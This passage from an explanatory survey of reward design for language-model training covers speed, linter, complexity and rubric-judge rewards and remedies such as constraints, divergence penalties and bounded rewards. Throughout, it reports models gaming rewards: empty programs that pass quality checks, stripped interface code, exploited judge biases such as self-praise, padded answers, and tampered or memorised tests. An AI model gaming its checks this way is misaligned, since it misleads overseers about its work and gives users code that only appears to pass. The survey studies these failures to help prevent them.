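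When code is rewarded for speed, the rules need to check more than whether a new kernel exists. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists programs that run a custom kernel but don't use its result, and others that contain an optimised branch but never execute it.

### What the model learned from a better reward

CWM's top-half score was 30.7 percent after ordinary training on the original tests and 50.4 percent with larger tests, isolated timing and the combined pass-or-fail reward. Its correctness score was nearly the same in both cases, at 69.8 and 70.2. Ordinary training on the larger tests raised the top-half score to 35.6 percent, so the new reward accounts for about 15 of the 20 points gained, far more than the variation between training runs.

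The ranking of the training methods is more reliable than their exact scores. Chambon and colleagues rescored one 7B model's programs using two plausible corrections for timing drift, and the share in the top 10 percent was 41.1 percent under one and 5.8 percent under the other. The order of the training methods stayed much the same.

The speed gains carried over to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. When the researchers compared the speed of each model's median passing program, the speed-trained CWM won 83 percent of the comparisons that weren't draws. Its correctness fell, however, from 56.4 to 53.9 percent overall and from 29.8 to 25.8 percent on hard problems. Two Qwen models trained the same way also lost between 3 and 4 points, so the decline is probably real, though some of it also appeared in ordinary training on the enriched tests.

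Much of the speed came from modest changes. The researchers asked another language model to classify how the speed-trained model's best programs differed from those of a model with ordinary training. In 47 percent of the classified comparisons, the speed-trained model's program was faster because it read input or printed output more efficiently, and in 34 percent because of small savings such as tighter loops. In 13 percent, its running time grew more slowly with the size of the input. The fastest human solutions had that advantage in 22 percent of their comparisons with the ordinarily trained model's programs. These shares are approximate because the judging model identified the faster program only 68 percent of the time and about a fifth of the comparisons remained unclassified.

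Faster input handling helps anyone who runs the program, but a designer who wants better algorithms can't tell from the running time alone whether a speedup came from input handling or a better algorithm. The speed-trained models also tended to strip out class wrappers and unused interface code. These slow a program slightly, but other software may need them to call it. The training tests accepted programs without them, so the models could gain a little speed by removing them without losing reward. Chambon and colleagues suggest that a model meant for everyday use would need constraints that preserve the interface, or further training in following instructions.

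## What happens when code is rewarded for quality and documentation?

The interface code that the speed-trained models removed didn't affect the tests, because only other programmers and software need it. Readability and documentation are hard to reward for the same reason. They matter when somebody has to understand or change a program, perhaps months later, and no automatic check can measure that during training. Designers therefore reward what they can calculate from the program's text, usually linter warnings, complexity formulas, overlap with a reference comment, or a score from another language model.

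### Linters, complexity formulas and judges

A linter compares code with a list of rules without running it. The Python linters Pylint and Ruff report problems such as unused variables and inconsistent names. The score is usually the number of warnings, or the number per thousand lines. The easiest way to lower the number is to write less code, since an empty file breaks almost no rules. Most linters also let a programmer switch off a warning with a special comment.

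Complexity formulas count features of a program's structure. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points in a function plus one. The Maintainability Index combines it with the number of lines and with a quantity called Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols. One common version, scaled so that 100 is best, is

MI = (100/171) × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L)

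where V is the volume, G the cyclomatic complexity and L the number of lines. A function with V = 1,000, G = 11 and L = 40 scores 43. If a model cuts it into two functions, each with V = 500, G = 6 and L = 20, each half scores 52, even if the cut makes the logic harder to follow.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of ways to improve model-written code, cites a case in which effectively empty output had a perfect Maintainability Index. Complexity scores do carry some information. Another study in the review pooled about 24,000 ratings of code and found that cognitive complexity, a score that gives extra weight to nested code, correlates with how long people need to understand a program. Results were mixed on whether it also correlates with how correctly they understand it.

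A language model can also act as a judge and grade a program's readability. Adding comments or renaming variables may be enough to change the grade. In one experiment that Kadam cites, superficial edits like these shifted the scores that every judge tested gave.

Evidence conflicts on how well judges match human opinion. On one benchmark, judges' readability scores had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam's judge, Claude Opus 5.5 with a correction for length, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average rating of two people, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with each other. A newer model and more detailed instructions may explain the difference. Neither result covers programs from a model trained to maximize the judge's scores.

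### Rewarding clean code and passing tests together

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined tests with automatic analysis of the code. Their method, REAL, checks maintainability with MyPy, a tool that reports missing type labels in Python programs and operations that don't fit their inputs, such as dividing a piece of text by a number. For security, they built a detector that looks for ways in which unchecked user input could reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query. The reward is

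R = α × q + (1 − α) × (share of tests passed)

where q is 1 if the analysis finds no problem and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance. A program that can't run gets −1. Unlike the gated rewards for speed, this is a weighted sum, so a clean program that runs but fails every test still earns α.

When the researchers first rewarded quality alone, on a security dataset, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. The detector found no flaws in these because there was no code to examine. In a later ablation, they trained with each part of the reward separately and got less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of maintainability problems on which the program met each standard, for the smallest and largest of three models.

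| Model | Reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy problem | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Before training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| | Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| | Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| | Tests and quality | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | Before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| | Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| | Quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
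| | Tests and quality | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

With quality as the only reward, the small model almost stopped solving problems, while the large model's solve rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The large model already solved more than half the problems, and it could satisfy MyPy by adding type labels without changing what its programs did. That was probably easier for it to discover than writing an empty program. A quality-only reward therefore risks collapse but doesn't always cause it.

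The combined reward for correctness and cleanliness didn't make the code less correct. The large model solved as many problems as it did when rewarded only for passing tests, and the small one solved more. MyPy can catch real mistakes, so the two goals may have supported each other in this case.

The security results show more clearly how a quality can decline when the reward leaves it out. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote database code with no detected flaw on 75 of 85 test problems. After training on tests alone, it did so on only 5. A program that pastes a user's input straight into a database query can still pass the tests, so rewarding test results alone did not discourage this flaw. With both rewards, the detector found no flaws in any of the 85 programs, and the pass rate was 86 percent, compared with 87 percent for tests alone.

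Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same tools that supplied the reward, so these scores can't show whether the model learned to score well in ways that don't help people. MyPy also checks only part of what makes code maintainable. A programmer can satisfy many of its rules by labelling every value "Any", which gives a reader no information about the value's type, and it doesn't check whether variable names are descriptive, so it accepts a name like x1.

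### Can static checks replace tests?

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, give evidence that training without tests doesn't necessarily harm a model's programs. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on difficult coding problems, using five rewards in separate runs: correct output format, valid syntax, static checking (analysing the code without running it), textual similarity and passing tests. They concluded that static checking improved performance in three of the four models and cut training time by up to half for some.

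Performance here means only the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt, across five problem sets. The results show that static checks can help a model write correct programs, but Ouyang and colleagues did not report whether the programs became easier to read.

The gains in correctness also varied. Dream-Coder improved on all five sets, by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points. Seed-Coder improved on four, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, it solved only one more than before. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-Coder, got worse on three sets, losing 5.4 points on one of them. Even so, none of the four models collapsed into writing empty programs.

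Similarity was a less reliable reward. It raised the HumanEval score of DiffuCoder, which refines a whole draft instead of writing from left to right, but cut its LiveCodeBench score from 13.4 to 7.1 percent. Adding the format and test rewards together also did harm, lowering DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2 to 47.6 percent, although each reward alone left it at 59 percent or more. When the researchers instead introduced format, syntax, static checking and tests in stages, the best schedule reached 64.6 percent.

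Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues included a score from the Ruff linter in the weighted sum that raised a small model's success rate on basic Python problems. They assigned each linter warning to the tokens that caused it. They too reported only whether programs ran and passed, so it is unknown whether the style improved.

### What else changes when training targets one quality

Kadam gathered 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026. Of the 124 that used training, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any other quality they had not targeted. Across all 628 studies, 70 measured such a quality. So when a study trains a model to write secure code, we usually can't learn from it whether the code became harder to read.

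In the review, correctness did not usually fall when the targeted quality improved, at least among results that reported both. Of the 561 results in which the targeted quality improved, 400 reported correctness, which fell in 27 and was mixed in 65. The counts are approximate because a language model extracted them, and a second person disagreed with about a fifth of the recorded directions of effect.

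Kadam then compared ten techniques on the same problems. Most called the model several times, so any improvement might have come from the extra attempts. For a fair baseline, Kadam used best-of-four sampling, keeping the program with the best weighted linter score among those that passed the visible tests.

One technique was to train two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed their tests and had no linter findings. The results here are for the larger model. Every method except the first was allowed up to four calls per problem.

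| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score, 1 to 5 | HumanEval+ (%) | New contest problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1 | 27.7 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0 | 29.1 |
| Revision guided by linters | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 86.1 | 28.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3 | 28.1 |

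Revision guided by linters left the fewest warnings, but the judge scored best-of-four higher. This pattern held for all four models in the main comparison. Reinforcement learning left a third fewer warnings than best-of-four, but for this model the differences in complexity and in the judge's score were within the margin of error. For the smaller Gemma model, the judge's score rose by 0.17, a small but clear gain. Kadam pooled the human ratings for the two models and found no clear difference.

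The trained model scored 7.7 points lower on HumanEval+, an older set of problems, than the untrained model did with one program per problem. The fall did not recur on contest problems published after training, and the smaller model's HumanEval+ score did not fall. Kadam suggests that the original model had seen the old problems in training, or that its score of 96 percent was so high that it was more likely to fall than rise. The results on the new problems can't rule out a loss of less than about six points. The reward clearly reduced the warnings it counted, but there is little evidence that it made code more readable.

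A similar gap appeared in a wider comparison of published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Of the 29 techniques that targeted security, 23 produced fewer detected flaws than a best-of-several baseline, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that both worked and were secure. Some of the differences behind these counts are small enough to be due to chance.

Across thirteen current models, those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with fewer warnings (a correlation of −0.96) and received higher scores from the judge. This suggests that models can get better at solving problems without writing messier code. It doesn't show that rewarding correctness caused the better style, since the models also differed in size, data and other training.

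### Can documentation be rewarded for helping readers?

An early reward for documentation compared a model's comments with comments people had written. In 2018, Yao Wan and colleagues trained a model to describe pieces of code, and rewarded it using BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation. In its standard form,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the model's comment that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. B is 1 unless the comment is shorter than the reference, in which case B is less than 1 and lowers the score.

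Suppose a function sorts a list in ascending order, and the reference comment is "returns the list sorted in ascending order". If a model writes "descending" instead of "ascending", its comment is wrong but still gets a BLEU score of 0.64, because most of the word sequences match. "Arranges the items from smallest to largest" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. BLEU also gives no credit for a useful warning that the reference omits. A model can easily raise its score by using stock phrases common in reference comments, such as "returns the".

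A reward could count the functions that have a description, but a model can satisfy it by turning each function's name into a sentence. A language model judge could detect a false word in a comment, such as "descending", if it checked the comment against the code. But Kadam cites a study in which language model judges preferred longer explanations of code while developers preferred shorter ones. Training a model on such a judge's scores could make its documentation longer and less useful.

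A more direct test would be to give people the program and its documentation, ask them to use or change the program, and compare their success with that of people who had no documentation. Yao and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, and Kadam did not run this test. Kadam's review can't settle whether anyone else has trained a model on documentation and tested it this way, because it excludes studies whose product is comments rather than code.

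### Judges that misapply a rubric

A rubric reward divides a judge's opinion into separate criteria. A documentation rubric might ask whether each function has a description, whether the description lists the errors the function can raise, and whether every statement is true. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that it considers met:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

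where s is 1 for a criterion that the judge considers met and 0 otherwise. A designer can also penalise an unwanted feature by giving credit for its absence. The score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both failures in medical and science answers rather than in code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies then marked the answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science ones.

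At regular checks during training, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Using the stronger judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not grow.

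The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if it were stated, or accepted statements that were on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. A judge of documentation could make the same mistakes, for example by crediting a description that lists a function's inputs when the criterion also requires the possible errors.

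A judge's biases can also influence the score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge towards certain words, a set format, blessing phrases or self-praise. Again, the tasks were instruction following and healthcare, not code. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On instruction following, it began exploiting favoured words at about step 116 of training and self-praise at about step 478. After training with the self-praise bias, it scored 23.7 percent on a separate test, compared with 33.3 percent after training without a planted bias.

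Across the six settings, models tended to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature already occurred more often in good answers. If the same applies to code, a judge's bias toward comments could be easy to exploit, because well-written programs often have comments. However, six settings is a small sample, and the planted bonuses may be larger than the biases of ordinary judges.

### Rubrics that leave things out

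Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bad answer. *Rubric Armor* (2026), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives it full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions by having the panel of models compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

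The rubrics' weighting is a plausible explanation. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent rewarded accuracy or the absence of faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test other weights, so the link remains a correlation. The judges without a rubric are also language models, not patients or doctors. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, but most of the weight in those rubrics also rewards the presence of content.

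A linter counts faults, so a model can raise its score by writing less, as with the empty programs in the REAL experiments. A rubric that mostly rewards the presence of content instead encourages the model to write more, which for documentation could mean comments on every line.

Rubric Armor tries to find omissions in a rubric before it is used for training. One model writes answers that satisfy the rubric but have a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch them. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one attempt. On the two coding sets, the gains were only about 3 percentage points. These results also come from choosing between existing answers, which is an easier test than holding up while a model is trained against the rubric.

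### How the gold score rises and falls with a rubric reward

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models also occurs with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics, again not on code, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of medical or research questions, and its grade served as the gold score.

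For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On research questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak to about 46 percent at step 600, by which point every answer had reached the maximum length. The gold score is still a language model's rating, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

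The remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 point because of a single criterion, while another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both answers keep an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement, though the researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

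| 8-billion-parameter model | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400 to 600 | Research: peak | Research: steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the late decline but didn't stop it, and it hardly changed the peak on medical questions. Results were less consistent for smaller models, and for the smallest one on medical questions, dropping half the criteria didn't change the late average. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 60 percent of the criteria dropped than with the full rubric. It also did slightly worse than with the full rubric under an alternative method that gave more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differed most.

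Randomly dropping criteria helps less when several of them measure nearly the same thing. If three such criteria each have an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than any of these changes. On research questions, the model trained on the full rubric had a gold score of 67.5 percent near step 200, while the models trained with dropout had fallen to about 53 percent by step 600. But to find the peak, the stronger judge has to grade the model regularly, and it costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

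## Which reward designs keep training close to the intention?

Early stopping limits the harm from a flawed reward but doesn't fix the flaw. Designers can also change how training uses the reward, or look for its faults before training begins. Most of these remedies need information that the reward doesn't contain, such as a trusted policy or a person's ranking of examples.

### Secondary aims as constraints

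Designers who want documented programs may not want ever more documentation. A constraint expresses this. Training maximises the main reward while keeping the average documentation score at 0.8 or above. The usual method adds the constraint to the objective with a weight μ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = J_main + μ × (J_doc − 0.8)

Here J is again the expected return. Training changes the policy to increase L, and after each batch it also changes the multiplier:

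new μ = old μ + step size × (0.8 − average documentation score), but never below 0

With a step size of 0.1, an average score of 0.5 raises the weight by 0.03, and an average of 0.9 lowers it by 0.01. If the model keeps documenting its programs well enough, the weight falls to zero and training concentrates on the main reward.

A constraint differs from a term in a composite reward only if its weight, the multiplier, keeps changing during training. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from constraints but keeps the multipliers fixed, and its derivation shows that the result is an ordinary weighted sum.

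A constraint on an average can also hide individual failures. A model that must pass 90 percent of tests on average can write nine perfect programs and one that fails every test. A gate on each program is therefore a better way to enforce correctness, with average constraints left for qualities that can acceptably vary between programs.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop training from pushing any part of a composite reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging several other text measures. As each reward rose, estimated quality first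 improved and then declined, and they called the turning point the reward's proxy point.

Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of scores differed from the two proxy points found separately. The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the original while holding both rewards at the best combination. Its multipliers could become negative, which pushed a score back down if it overshot. Another version, which set only minimum scores, let the intent score keep rising and finished slightly worse.

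Both versions beat training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues tuned the fixed weights with an equal number of runs. The method with exact targets also held up better when training lasted three times as long. But the targets had to be accurate, because quality levelled off too early when they were 10 percent too low, and overoptimisation returned when they were 10 percent too high.

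Finding the targets required a measure of true quality, which designers often lack. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and had to compare that model's scores with a gold model's to find the proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues later searched for the targets within a single run. This saved computation but still required regular quality scores. Their evidence comes from one small model and two rewards.

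The changing weights can also make training unstable. The standard guarantee covers the average of the policies during training, so the final policy may still be swinging from one side of a threshold to the other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum scores for secondary aims and presents a method whose final policy is proven to converge.

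*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes furthest by setting a robot's main reward to zero and describing the whole task through constraints, so that training finds all the weights. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints. It is easier to choose a minimum documentation score than to decide how much speed better documentation is worth, but their objection holds when the score is a bad measure of documentation, because setting a minimum doesn't improve the measure.

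### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually write a reward with familiar behaviour in mind. In the traffic simulation where a car learned to block the ramp, average speed is a good guide to commuting time as long as people drive normally. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so observing them would not have revealed the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions of a trusted policy, and penalise the learner for leaving those states and actions.

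The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, and small differences there can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a learner gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

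χ² = average of (new frequency / trusted frequency) − 1

The average is over the actions the new policy takes, and the ratio is how many times as frequent each action has become. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so an action that has become 1,000 times as frequent counts as 1,000 in the first average but only 6.9 in the KL divergence.

This matters for heavy-tailed rewards where a KL penalty fails. In the earlier example, outputs scoring above t had an original probability of 1/t³, and the KL divergence shrank towards zero as t grew. The chi-squared divergence instead rises, from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out this policy. It would not rule out every such policy, because with an original probability of 1/t^1.5 the chi-squared divergence also shrinks as t grows.

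Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward for any policy that stays within the states and actions the trusted policy covers:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the trusted policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy rises by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, the bound is −1, so the true reward could fall. The theorem does not guarantee that an improvement exists. Designers also need an estimate of r to use it.

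The researchers tested the penalties in five environments with faulty proxies. This table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
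| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

Penalties on actions prevented disaster in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations the resulting policies did about as well as the trusted policy or slightly worse. The penalty on states and actions improved on the trusted policy in all four environments where it applied. These results are optimistic because the researchers picked the penalty weight that gave the most true reward, which designers can't measure during ordinary training.

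For a chatbot that writes a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states. Only the choice of divergence can matter there, and the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is within the variation between runs. A coding agent that edits files and runs commands over many turns is more like the glucose case, because a few unusual edits can put it in a situation the trusted policy never reached.

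State visits are hard to measure in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network was undertrained and the learner still visited states the trusted policy never reached. They trained the network for longer and had the learner maximise the true reward in the worst case consistent with r. In the example above, their bound is 0.6 instead of 0.33 when χ² is 1, and −0.79 instead of −1 when χ² is 4.

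The researchers trained their policies for the worst possible true reward, so it is unsurprising that these policies did better than the earlier method's in that case. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and they tried several values in each environment.

Both methods also depend on the trusted policy being trustworthy. If a starting model tampers with its tests in 1 percent of runs, a model that tampers in every run can have a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from it.

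### Bounding the reward

A bound on the reward limits how much a learner can gain from any one exploit. In Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the learner's reward depends on how much better the reward model scores its answer (r) than an answer from the starting model (r_ref):

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points raises the reward to 0.88, a lead of 4 raises it to 0.98, and the next 6 points add less than 0.02. Fu and colleagues chose this curve because they found the low range of scores safer to optimise than the high range. The reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer over the reference.

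Although this bounded reward is called reward shaping, it replaces the original reward instead of adding hints to it, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always leads by 4 points, while another leads by 10 half the time and by 0 otherwise. The erratic policy has the higher average lead, 5 points against 4. With the bounded reward, it averages 0.75 and the steady policy averages 0.98.

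Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with PPO, then had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's. After a correction for length, the trained model's answers won only 0.1 percent of comparisons when training used the raw reward and 70.8 percent when it used the bounded reward. Rescaling each reward to lie between the lowest and highest seen so far worked nearly as well, at 67.0 percent. Clipping extreme rewards failed completely, possibly because the clipping limits followed the running average of the reward, so the ceiling could rise along with the scores.

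These comparisons used a weak KL penalty, and raising it also reduced the hacking, so the weak penalty was partly responsible for the collapse under the raw reward. In further tests, the bounded reward prevented similar collapses in larger Gemma and Llama models, while a Qwen model trained stably with either reward. Two authors judged 200 answers by hand and preferred the trained model's answers about 70 percent of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 percent.

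Bounding the reward barely raised the best quality reached during training. It mainly kept quality near that peak for longer, which makes early stopping easier. The effect was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because large rewards mainly disrupt PPO's value network, which GRPO doesn't have. A bound also can't help when an exploit's reward is within the normal range, as when a program that stores the test answers gets the same reward as a correct program.

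### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could also treat its reward function as a clue to what its designers want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never considers lava, so her reward says nothing reliable about it. Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

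P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

The constant β represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The engineer's test environment had no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about the value of lava, and the robot's beliefs about it do not change.

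Suppose the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A direct route crosses one such square and is otherwise worth 5, while a detour is worth 4.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Uncertainty about the true reward doesn't by itself protect the robot, because a robot that maximises the average reward across the possibilities still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose lowest possible reward is highest, which takes it around the lava.

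In grid-world tests, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors had always agreed during design but disagreed about lava. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In coding, the equivalent of the two sensors could be a passing test report and a program that works on new inputs. These agree while a model writes honest solutions, but once it can edit the tests, they can pass even when the program doesn't work.

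Caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases. Their method also had to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and it assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. That assumption is much stronger for software than for a small grid.

### Checking a reward before training

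Training a policy and watching it is an expensive way to find a bad reward, and it tempts designers to fit the reward to one algorithm. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani and colleagues propose comparing the reward's ranking of sample runs with a person's ranking. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of runs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 when the rankings fully agree and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

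In their driving example, the reward is 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car. Suppose a person prefers the parked car but otherwise agrees with the reward. The person and the reward then agree on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient is 0.67. With a crash penalty of −100, the risky driver averages −1, so the reward also ranks the parked car higher and the coefficient rises to 1.

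The designer doesn't need to know the true reward to use the coefficient. Adding potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if all the runs have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the hungry-and-thirsty grid world where many experts had written faulty rewards. With it, participants were 41 percent more successful at selecting rewards that trained good policies, and 82 percent preferred having it. However, they chose among existing rewards, which is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) studies practitioners who tune rewards by hand for a simulated lunar lander, and also uses the coefficient as a training objective for learned rewards.

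In a related check on their speed rewards, Chambon and colleagues ran human-written programs of known quality through each candidate reward before training and measured whether better programs passed more often. Rewards whose pass rate rose more consistently with quality tended to produce models that wrote more programs that were both fast and correct, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Neither check can reveal an exploit that is missing from the sample.

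### Rewards written by language models

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated the trial and error of reward design. GPT-4 read a robot simulator's source code and wrote several reward functions. The system trained a policy on each, kept the reward whose policy did best on a separate measure of success, and gave GPT-4 a summary of the results for the next round. Its rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks.

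Eureka relied heavily on that separate measure. People had already defined success, and Eureka searched for rewards that helped a robot learn to achieve it. Expert rewards are also a modest standard for comparison, since many of them failed in Booth and colleagues' experiment.

The 2026 tests in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* show how a search can select bad policies when its measure of success is faulty. A search that kept the highest scorers on HumanoidBench's standard reward would have kept the nine policies that moved unnaturally. Restricting the language model to potentials would stop its bonuses from making it more rewarding to finish late, but it wouldn't correct a faulty measure of success.

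### Sparse or dense rewards

Some developers respond to these difficulties by rewarding only the final outcome. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with R1-Zero, which learned to reason using simple rules that rewarded correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because of the risk of reward hacking, and because retraining them would take more computation and complicate the process. It did use learned rewards for general helpfulness in the full R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to hacking.

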